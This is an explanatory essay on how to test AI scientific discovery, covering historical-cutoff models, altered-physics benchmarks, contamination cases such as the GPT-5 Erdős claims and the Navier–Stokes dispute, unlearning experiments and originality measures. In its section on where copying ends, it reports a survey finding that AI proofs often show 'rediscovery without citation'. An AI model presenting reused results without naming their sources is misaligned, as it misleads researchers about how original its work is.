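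Language is another problem for the relativity test. TypewriterLM's sources are in English, and talkie's are almost entirely in English, but Einstein and Minkowski published their main papers in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote their survey of the new calculus in French. Only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from its collection of scientific papers, which are from the Royal Society in London, though its books also cover science. An English-only model would therefore lack much of what a well-read physicist knew in 1911.

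These models are so weak in general that failing to make a later breakthrough would not mean much. On the harder part of a school science test with mostly four-choice questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, only slightly better than guessing. Part of the gap between it and modern models comes from the unfamiliar language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues also showed talkie and related historical models examples of computer programs and asked them for new ones. The only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example.

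A failure would be more informative if the same model had made some easier discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest testing historical models on inventions from soon after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. A model's failure to reach relativity would be evidence about relativity's difficulty if the model could reach many results of that kind. If it could reach none of them, the testers would learn only that they needed a better model.

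### Attempts so far

No historical model is known to have derived general relativity. The GPT-1900 project has tried something similar with the physics of the early 20th century. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Its prompts present experimental results that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why its physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version scored highest. We can't tell from a single score whether the model ever proposed the central new idea, that light comes in separate packets of energy.

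The prompts also give the model some hindsight, because they pick out the few experimental results that led to quantum theory.

Leaks of later material make the result even harder to interpret. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900. Version 6 appears to build on that model, since its description gives the same token count, 22 billion. Luo and colleagues add that the conversational version of GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models had written freely. The project has since made a version from pre-1900 text only. It also has a model called *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, which covers Lorentz's theory but not special relativity. Its earlier cutoff would make it suitable for testing the steps that a 1911 model could look up.

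Using a modern model and hiding what it knows would avoid the shortage of old text, but this doesn't work well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later. Removing names doesn't always hide that knowledge either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the old theory. It was right 87% of the time when the explanations had their usual names, and about half the time, no better than chance, when they didn't. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, apparently because it recognized the expression 1/√(1 − v²) whatever the symbols were called.

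### Worlds with different laws

Testers can write a simulation with altered physical laws, let the model run experiments in it, and compare its conclusions with those laws. The model can't have read the answer, so testers can use the most capable models available instead of ones trained only on old text.

One of these benchmarks, NewtonBench, changes familiar equations. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example in which gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so doubling the distance leaves 35% of the force instead of 25%. NewtonBench has 27 tasks in each of 12 areas of physics, and the tasks vary in the difficulty of the law and the complexity of the system around it (*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, 2026). *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading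 models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that even slight measurement noise halved their performance.

Wiemann and colleagues object that such tasks give the model most of the structure, because it knows which quantities matter and roughly what the equation looks like. Their benchmark has 22 worlds with stranger laws, including invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. Over a limited number of rounds, the model places test particles and sees how they move. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. The model passes if the program's prediction error is below 10% and another model gives the explanation at least 9 points out of 10.

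Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models tested, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but didn't give the best explanations. Its pass rate stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. They compare this with the history of relativity. Lorentz had the correct equations for moving objects before Einstein explained them with a simple principle, so a test that scored only predictions would have given them the same mark.

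Models also fall back on the physics they know. Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of three unfamiliar worlds and asked them to work out the rules, state them precisely and make predictions. In one world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), not mass times acceleration. If someone pushes an object from rest with constant force for twice as long, it goes twice as far in that world but four times as far in ours. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a third world with new laws in four areas. In the third world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount because they had reverted to real physics.

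### Noticing that something is wrong

In all these tests, the task reveals that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. Its simulated room contains balls and boxes, and in 14 of the room's 15 versions one physical law is different. In one version, a red ball drifts north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly stops the drift. The model may move things and build instruments. Its only goal is to "explore freely and report what you learn."

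GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 17% of its runs (7 of 42). The other 11 models never did. In the room with the drifting ball, GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again, dropped its planned experiment and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 29% (12 of 42), and it needed fewer steps. The increase shows how much a hint in the question can help, and asking a historical model about Mercury's orbit would also give it a hint. Allowing more steps didn't help, because GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 either way. Preventing it from building instruments lowered the rate to 5%.

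The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the rest may be smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 7 of its 42 runs, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra's 8, but none of its reports passed the check on experimental support. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. A report also fails that check if even one claim lacks support, and Claude explored for about twice as many steps, so it may have made more claims. Experts would need to read the reports to determine how large the gap is.

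### What altered worlds leave out

Artificial worlds and historical tests could help explain why AI has found no successor to general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that no simple, testable successor is within reach. This explanation would become more plausible if a system could discover theories in artificial worlds but not in ours.

But the artificial worlds are much simpler than ours. They contain a few dozen objects at most, and their designers wrote the laws as short programs, so the concepts needed to state the answer already exist. Einstein had to use a kind of geometry that physicists hadn't applied to gravity before. A model that finds an unusual force law hasn't shown that it could do the same.

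The old theory's errors are also much easier to see in these worlds. The pass mark in *DiscoverPhysics* allows a prediction error of up to 10%. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, and Newton's theory is wrong by 43 arcseconds, about one part in 12 million. Newton's theory would easily have passed the prediction half of that test, so a model would have had no reason to look for a better one.

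## How can contamination pass for discovery?

A model can't look up the laws of a world that testers have just invented. On real problems, though, an answer or a strong hint can reach it in at least five ways:

- Someone solved the problem in print, but lists still show it as open.
- The result is unpublished, but earlier papers contain most of it.
- People's unpublished work reaches the company that develops the model.
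- Someone publishes a solution after the test comes out, and later models train on it or find it online.
- The wording of the problem gives part of the answer away.

None of these requires anyone to cheat, and the people who announce a discovery may sincerely believe in it.

### Solved in print but listed as open

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified 10 Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

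Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on the site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Weil deleted the post.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later described the work more carefully in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that were already solved. Sawhney and Sellke report that the literature contained partial progress on ten other problems, and that a misprint was corrected in one more. These are probably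 the "11 others" in the original posts.

GPT-5 was useful because it turned up papers that the site's own curator had missed. But "found solutions" can mean working out a proof or finding a paper that contains one, and most readers would have taken Weil to mean the first.

AI solutions that look new often turn out to have precedents. *From Solvers to Research* gives figures from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. In 57 cases, AI worked with little human help and nobody had identified comparable earlier work, while in another 24, somebody identified comparable work afterwards. So about 30% of the 81 solutions that could at first have looked new had a precedent. The share could rise as people keep searching, although "comparable" work may only resemble the solution.

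### Most of the answer in print

Google's AI co-scientist is a system of AI agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. A team that included the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different kinds of bacteria. The team already knew from its own experiments that the DNA spreads by taking tails from various phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and use their tails to inject DNA.

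*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) says that the question took years to resolve and that its answer "remained unpublished". According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, the researchers put the question to the AI co-scientist before anyone on the team had shared the findings publicly. Two days later the system returned several suggestions, one of which was correct.

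Critics pointed out that the system had been given the team's 2023 paper, which already reported that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has acknowledged that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and said the system put the bits together.

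The two accounts are compatible. Nobody had published the final answer, so the system didn't copy it. But the central idea of tail theft was in the material it received, and the main remaining step was to drop a restriction. The system may have taken that step only because it overlooked the restriction that had held the researchers back.

The team could measure how much the 2023 paper helped by running the system again without it. But the paper may be in the underlying model's training data, so a clean comparison would need a model with an earlier training cutoff.

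### Navier–Stokes and the Codex drafts

A mathematician can solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, by proving either that a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth or that it can break down. A proof of breakdown may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 does. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge had just proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, or internal friction. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's through its coding tool Codex.

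Buckmaster says the pair had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI staff told him the model didn't look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He was also suspicious of the choice of a breakdown with an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. Still, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as writing, "I do not know whether our data was used," and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

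According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumor on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all those still open. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first found a breakdown in the Euler equations without any outside force, which persuaded the company to focus on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs "differ significantly".

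At first OpenAI also wrote that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI added this denial to its own account after investigating.

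Outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial, because only OpenAI has the training records. The denial covers 15 August, when the pair obtained their Euler result, but not their drafts from earlier in the year, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. The dates don't rule out contamination either, because OpenAI says it began training the new model on 28 August, after the pair had their result.

But the shared approach is weak evidence of a leak. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy had been published, and OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet. Two groups that read the same papers may well try the same strategy. Awan concludes that the available evidence gives no basis for saying that OpenAI trained on the pair's unpublished proof.

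Nobody disputes that the rumor prompted OpenAI's effort. Even a rumor with no mathematical content is a hint, because it suggests that a problem may now be solvable and is worth a large budget.

The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author and proposed that Buckmaster alone write a paper presenting OpenAI's result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit but has apologized for one remark. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement. It recognizes that the pair were first to prove their Euler result and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

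### Solutions that arrive later

A list of open problems starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of their OpenFrontiers collection, they found that four of its open problems had been solved in 2026 and moved them to the solved group. One was whether the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational. They also dropped a supposedly recent discovery because its answer was already in the older literature.

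Each published solution leaves one fewer problem for testing later models. People and AI systems solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures in about two months. If they kept solving a quarter of the remaining conjectures every two months, about 12 would be left after a year. A model that failed on all 12 could have a true success rate of up to 22%, compared with 4.3% for a model that failed on all 68. The actual decline may be slower, because many of the 17 solutions came from a single release.

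### Questions that give away the answer

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much hints in a prompt's wording can help. They trained small language models to forget well-known algorithms, then asked the models to reinvent them. Some prompts contained no hint, some described the general approach and some explained every step.

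A general hint helped much more with some algorithms than with others. One model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never reinvented the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest paths through a network in which some links have negative lengths, in 128 attempts without a hint. With a general hint, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. Across all 20 algorithms, general hints raised its average success rate only from 7% to 13%.

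Even the prompts without hints contained useful information. One was a request for an algorithm that finds shortest paths in O(N²) time, meaning that the number of steps grows with the square of the network's size. The model could infer from this that such a fast algorithm exists, which its inventor could not have known beforehand.

In ordinary tests, the hints are accidental, like the revealing comments that Yao and colleagues removed from their Lean files. Testers can avoid one common hint by asking for a proof or disproof without saying which is right, as in Bloom's benchmark.

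### Where copying ends

Using earlier work isn't always contamination. Tao writes of a problem's "degree of contamination" with earlier literature, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the range of degrees. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research.

In January 2026 Barreto announced a proof of Erdős problem 728 by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution found. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for an earlier solution to this problem and found none.

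The mathematician Carl Pomerance then published a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. Tao points out that the AI-generated proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly. This was partly because the original wording allowed trivial solutions, so people first had to work out what Erdős had meant.

Two possible tests for contamination give different results on such cases. One checks whether a published text already contained the answer, and the other checks whether a single earlier work came within a short step of it. The last case in the table is human work. In 1986, Don Swanson connected separate findings about fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. King describes this as a classic example of generating a new hypothesis from published literature.

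| Case | Answer already published? | One earlier work a short step away? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | Yes | Yes |
| Erdős problem 728 | None found | Yes, Pomerance's paper |
| Co-scientist and phage tails | No | Probably, the team's 2023 paper |
| Swanson and fish oil | No | No, it needed separate bodies of work |

The second test is hard to apply fairly, because a step often looks short only after someone has taken it. Pomerance already knew that the problem had a solution when he wrote the note, and he was adapting his own methods. The test would also disqualify much good human research. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, found that many of the proofs apply established methods in new settings. One uses a theorem from 1983 to answer a question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group F, and nobody would call a mathematician's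 proof contaminated for doing the same.

The first test is therefore the better definition of contamination, if it also covers unpublished texts that could have reached the model. Testers should still report the closest earlier work separately, because it helps show how original the solution is. They can't rely on the AI system to name that work. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns in the release. Tao quotes a declaration by mathematicians that asks authors who use AI to search actively for the sources behind their results.

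### Making a model forget

Testers could also try to remove a known result from a model and see whether the model can find it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed this test but didn't carry it out. Testers would have to remove the result, every rewording of it and any intermediate results that lead to it. They would then give the model only basic axioms and tools, and check any derivation it produces with a proof assistant such as Lean or with hidden tests.

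Zhao and colleagues have since tried a simpler version with 20 algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters:

1. They questioned the model about an algorithm and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it.
2. They checked with new questions that the model no longer described the algorithm, and tested its general abilities.
3. They gave it a programming problem that called for the algorithm, along with a tool for running code and feedback on failed attempts.
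4. They counted an attempt as successful if the program passed every test within a time limit based on the algorithm's speed.

When each model had 128 attempts and no hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. These tended to be simpler than the other nine, and they included none of the six algorithms rated most difficult on a programming website.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent these algorithms, because the models may retain some knowledge after being trained to forget them. On average, the models still revealed something about the target algorithm in 4% to 10% of the checks. The researchers also removed only the target and not its close relatives, as Yang had proposed. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, for example, works much like Prim's algorithm for connecting a network with the least total length,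 so a model that has forgotten one may be able to adapt the other. However, models trained to forget Prim's algorithm recovered it in at most 3% of attempts, even though they presumably still knew Dijkstra's.

Failures are ambiguous too, because the training may have damaged the models' ability to reason about such problems. Zhao and colleagues respond that step-by-step hints raised average success to between 47% and 73%. This shows that the models could still write the programs, but the hints supplied the idea the models were supposed to invent.

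In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithms' names. Recovery fell by 19% to 39%, which they interpret as overreliance on memorized knowledge. But names are a convenient shorthand, and people might do worse without them too.

### What each remedy leaves open

To reduce contamination, testers can also limit a model's searches to a dated snapshot of the literature. This keeps out newer solutions but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and the snapshot may even include the old, forgotten papers that caused the confusion in October 2025. Filtering problems by training cutoff addresses newly published solutions if the developer reports the cutoff accurately and the model hasn't learned from unpublished solutions.

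Private problems offer broader protection, but the people who write them can be wrong about what is already online. First Proof's organizers tried their first set of problems on language models to check that no answers were in the training data. Scientific American reported that, soon after the problems came out, a solution to Martin Hairer's problem turned up online. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers also requires sending the problem to that developer, so the problem may no longer be private after the first test.

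*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) describes a problem chosen because it was missing from the mathematical literature. Google's co-scientist still found posts about the subject that one of the paper's authors had written on two websites. The posts contained no solutions, which the researchers could check because they knew what the system had retrieved. The drawback of using a problem missing from the literature is that it has no record of failed attempts.

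Searching for earlier solutions afterwards can greatly reduce the doubt about whether a solution is new, but can never remove it. If 30% of apparently new solutions have a published predecessor, and a thorough search finds it 80% of the time, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a predecessor exists from 30% to about 8%. Language models can help with this search, as GPT-5 did when it found the papers that Bloom had missed.

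| Remedy | Already in print | Partly in print | Unpublished human work | Later solutions | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Open | Open | Open | Closed for searches, open for training | Open |
| Filtering by cutoff | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Open |
| Private problems | Mostly closed | Partly closed | Closed if nobody shares the drafts | Closed until first use | Open |
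| Search for earlier work | Mostly closed | Partly closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Removing the result | Partly closed, for known results | Partly closed, for known results | Open | Partly closed | Open |

None of these remedies addresses hints in a question's wording. Testers also need neutrally worded questions, preferably checked by someone who can see how the wording might give away the answer.

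Leaks of unpublished work are the hardest for outsiders to investigate. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's training records could check whether they include the Codex drafts. OpenAI could also repeat the Navier–Stokes effort with a model trained before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project. Its success would show that their drafts weren't necessary. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model that old would also be much weaker.

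## How can one tell whether a solution contains new ideas?

A solution that nobody could have copied may still contain few new ideas. Researchers may solve an open problem by applying a known method, combining known methods in a new way, or inventing a method or theory. Finding a question worth asking is a fourth achievement, and it can come long before any solution.

| Achievement | Example |
|---|---|
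| Applying a known method | In OpenAI's October release, a model used a theorem from 1983 to answer a question about Thompson's group F. |
| Combining known methods | In May 2026 a model used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which is about points in a plane. |
| Inventing a method or theory | In 1929 Siegel introduced a way to prove that suitable auxiliary functions exist without writing them down. |
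| Finding a question | In 1859 Riemann conjectured where the zeros of the zeta function lie. |

Whether a proof contains new ideas depends on how finely we describe it. Siegel's argument uses the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if more than n letters go into n pigeonholes, at least two letters share one. So his invention was also an application of a very old idea. At the finest level of description, every Lean proof combines the same few axioms and rules, so none contains anything new, while at the coarsest level every solution to an open problem is new. People can therefore agree on every fact about a proof and still disagree about whether it is original.

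### Work that replaces a framework

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew a related distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most scientists do normal science, using a shared framework, or paradigm, of theories, methods and model solutions to solve puzzles. Astronomers who calculated orbits from Newton's laws were doing normal science. A scientific revolution replaces the framework, as relativity replaced Newton's physics.

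For Kuhn, the puzzles of normal science come with rules for recognizing a solution. An automatic verifier needs such rules in advance, so a benchmark that uses one mainly tests normal science, even if some of its problems turn out to need new theory.

People usually recognize a revolution only afterwards, partly because they judge new work by the old framework's standards, as Gordan did when he called Hilbert's proof theology. Whether an idea replaces a framework also depends on what other people later do with it. In 1900 Max Planck divided energy into small units to derive a formula for the light that hot objects emit. Kuhn argued in a later book that Planck didn't see this as a break with existing physics, and that others, including Einstein, recognized it as one about five years later. A grader in 1900 would have seen a successful formula with an odd step in its derivation.

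Kuhn wrote about natural science. Historians disagree about whether mathematics has revolutions at all, because old theorems usually stay true when the concepts change.

### The evidence up to August 2026

Epoch AI judged in July 2026 that AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory "from whole cloth" would be a significant step forward.

Two months earlier, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) had also described AI systems as "mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. The hardest case for this view was the unit distance counterexample, which appeared that same week. Quanta Magazine reported that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that it showed AI models can have "original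 ingenious ideas". But *A Discovery by Accident?* (vzocca) points out that every technique in the proof already existed. Mathematicians had already built the towers of number systems at its center for other purposes.

These accounts don't conflict, because Shankar's praise fits an unexpected combination of methods, while vzocca is describing the methods themselves. Both are compatible with Epoch AI's judgment, since the model combined known methods and didn't invent a theory.

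In August, after OpenAI announced ten more results, Gowers (2026) suggested in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had noticed that experts tended to be amazed at first, then decide that the approach wasn't very novel and that an expert with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. He doesn't present this as scientific evidence. He suggests that a more convincing sign of progress would be methods that are surprising, seem natural in hindsight and are hard to find by accident.

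Finding the "right small hint" may be most of the difficulty, though. Suppose an expert can think of 1,000 equally promising hints and needs a week to try each one. Finding the right one would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) also sorts the results into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques. But the number theorist James Maynard responded differently to another August result, Claude's progress on the zeros of the zeta function. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. This was an early impression, and one new idea isn't a new theory, but "rehashing" doesn't describe that kind of contribution.

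### A proof that experts have read

The best-studied case is OpenAI's October proof that none of the zeros the Riemann hypothesis concerns has a real part above 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof didn't require new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a result would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

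Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain properties. But its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict on its originality of "nothing much", followed by a question mark.

The experts' readings support Epoch AI's judgment about AI results, and they lend even more support to its warning that nobody can tell in advance which problems need new theory. If testers had listed this problem as one that needed new theory, they would have wrongly taken its solution as proof that AI could develop new theory.

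The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and another number theorist, Maksym Radziwiłł, had pioneered. They are therefore unusually good at recognizing what is old in it, but the proof may also look more familiar to them than it would to others.

### A proof that nobody can read

Nobody can yet say whether the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains new ideas. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge called his own attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading the 17 million lines of Lean code would take about 24 years at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year.

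Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but it can't check whether the methods are new. Counting the definitions that aren't in Mathlib wouldn't settle this either, because the proof also had to define a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the last 50 years of number theory, which suggests a huge combination of known methods, but it could also contain a new one. If someone found one, they would still have to work out whether it came from Claude or from Alpöge, who guided the work for months.

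De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Lean code falls short of that standard. But the standard concerns what readers get from a proof, so we can't use it to tell whether the search for the proof produced a new idea.

GPT-6 Astra's solutions to five conjectures on Bloom's list are easier to assess, because several are short or elementary. Bloom's comments suggest that the solutions use arguments people had overlooked, and he doesn't credit any of them with a new theory. Finding these arguments was still an achievement, because specialists had missed some of them for decades.

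### Measuring originality

Expert review is the most direct measure, but experts may struggle to find the new part of a proof. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's proofs has many pages of routine setup and introduces the step Yuen considers crucial, a way of aligning quantum states, deep in the paper and without comment. An expert can also judge that a step matters without knowing whether somebody has used it before. Yuen asked to hear from anyone who found the calculations familiar.

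Another approach is to see what later researchers do with a result. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index for patents, which other researchers have since applied to papers. In its common form it is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If i = 6, j = 2 and k = 2, then D = 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper has displaced earlier work, which is roughly what Kuhn meant by a revolution.

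The index works badly for papers that cite too little. A paper without references has j = 0 and k = 0, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If a model reuses an old method without citing its source, its solution could therefore look revolutionary.

Use by others is also slow to appear and hard to interpret. Within days of the unit distance result, people used related techniques to solve other important problems, which is good evidence that its combination of ideas was fruitful. The October result on the zeta function has at least one follow-up paper, and four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it, but those came from the same model. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later, so anyone who needs the October theorem can now cite a stronger one. People may stop citing the October result even though its proof is as original as before.

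A program can also measure how much a paper differs from earlier work. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues searched the reference lists of 17.9 million papers for pairs of journals that are rarely cited together. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to become highly cited. A measure like this would probably rate the unit distance proof as novel, but it would also give that rating to a pointless combination of distant fields.

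Comparing a solution's text with earlier papers can miss a new concept. Bessis says he wrote what he considers his most innovative preprint by taking about a dozen classical papers, replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones, and following the consequences. He calls this a "conceptual find-and-replace". A program that compared the preprint with those papers would have found almost nothing new.

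Researchers can also look at how many people find the same solution independently. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) reports that three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and that two said AI had found theirs. This suggests that current models could find the proof easily. But independent discovery doesn't rule out a new idea, since Gelfond and Schneider independently solved Hilbert's seventh problem in 1934. Litt adds that Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results after OpenAI announced them. Those cases are weaker evidence, because the announcements had revealed that existing models could solve the problems.

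### A theory based on training data

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a true statement that is absent from a model's training data. Rewording a known fact doesn't count. The paper builds on Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

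Their theory starts from "monofacts", statements that appear exactly once in the training data. If each of N documents contains one statement, and M statements appear only once, the monofact rate is μ = M/N. This rate is roughly the chance that the next document would contain a statement not seen before, according to a standard statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate. For example, if 200 of 1,000 documents contain a statement found nowhere else, about 20% of further documents should contain a new statement.

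A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, would therefore also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that nearly all are false, which makes discovery almost impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. Each has a chance of being true between α and β. If γ is the average chance for the frontier statements a model produces, the expected number of discoveries per false frontier statement is

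γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 50%, the model makes one discovery for each false statement, and at γ = 10%, one for every nine false statements. A model can improve this ratio by choosing safer candidates, but its discoveries then become more incremental.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove limits on how often a model makes discoveries. Leaving out the terms for calibration and sampling error, the chance that a statement it produces is a discovery lies between

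α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 60%, the range is 0.8% to 10%. A higher monofact rate raises both limits.

The proofs need strong assumptions. The training data must contain no false statements, each document must contain exactly one statement, and the model must never give a frontier statement the same probability as a statement from the training data. Real training data violate at least the first two assumptions.

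Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the main prediction more directly by training models from two families on datasets with different monofact rates. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the other was to change DNA sequences so that they regulate genes in a specified way. An output counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries, and the diversity of the training data couldn't explain this. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

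The researchers set the monofact rates themselves, so this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of existing models would be. But it concerns new statements rather than new ideas, so a formula that follows a familiar pattern counts as much as one that requires a new theory of materials. The theory also assumes a fixed, finite set of possible statements, whereas a revolution in Kuhn's sense can introduce concepts that make new statements possible.

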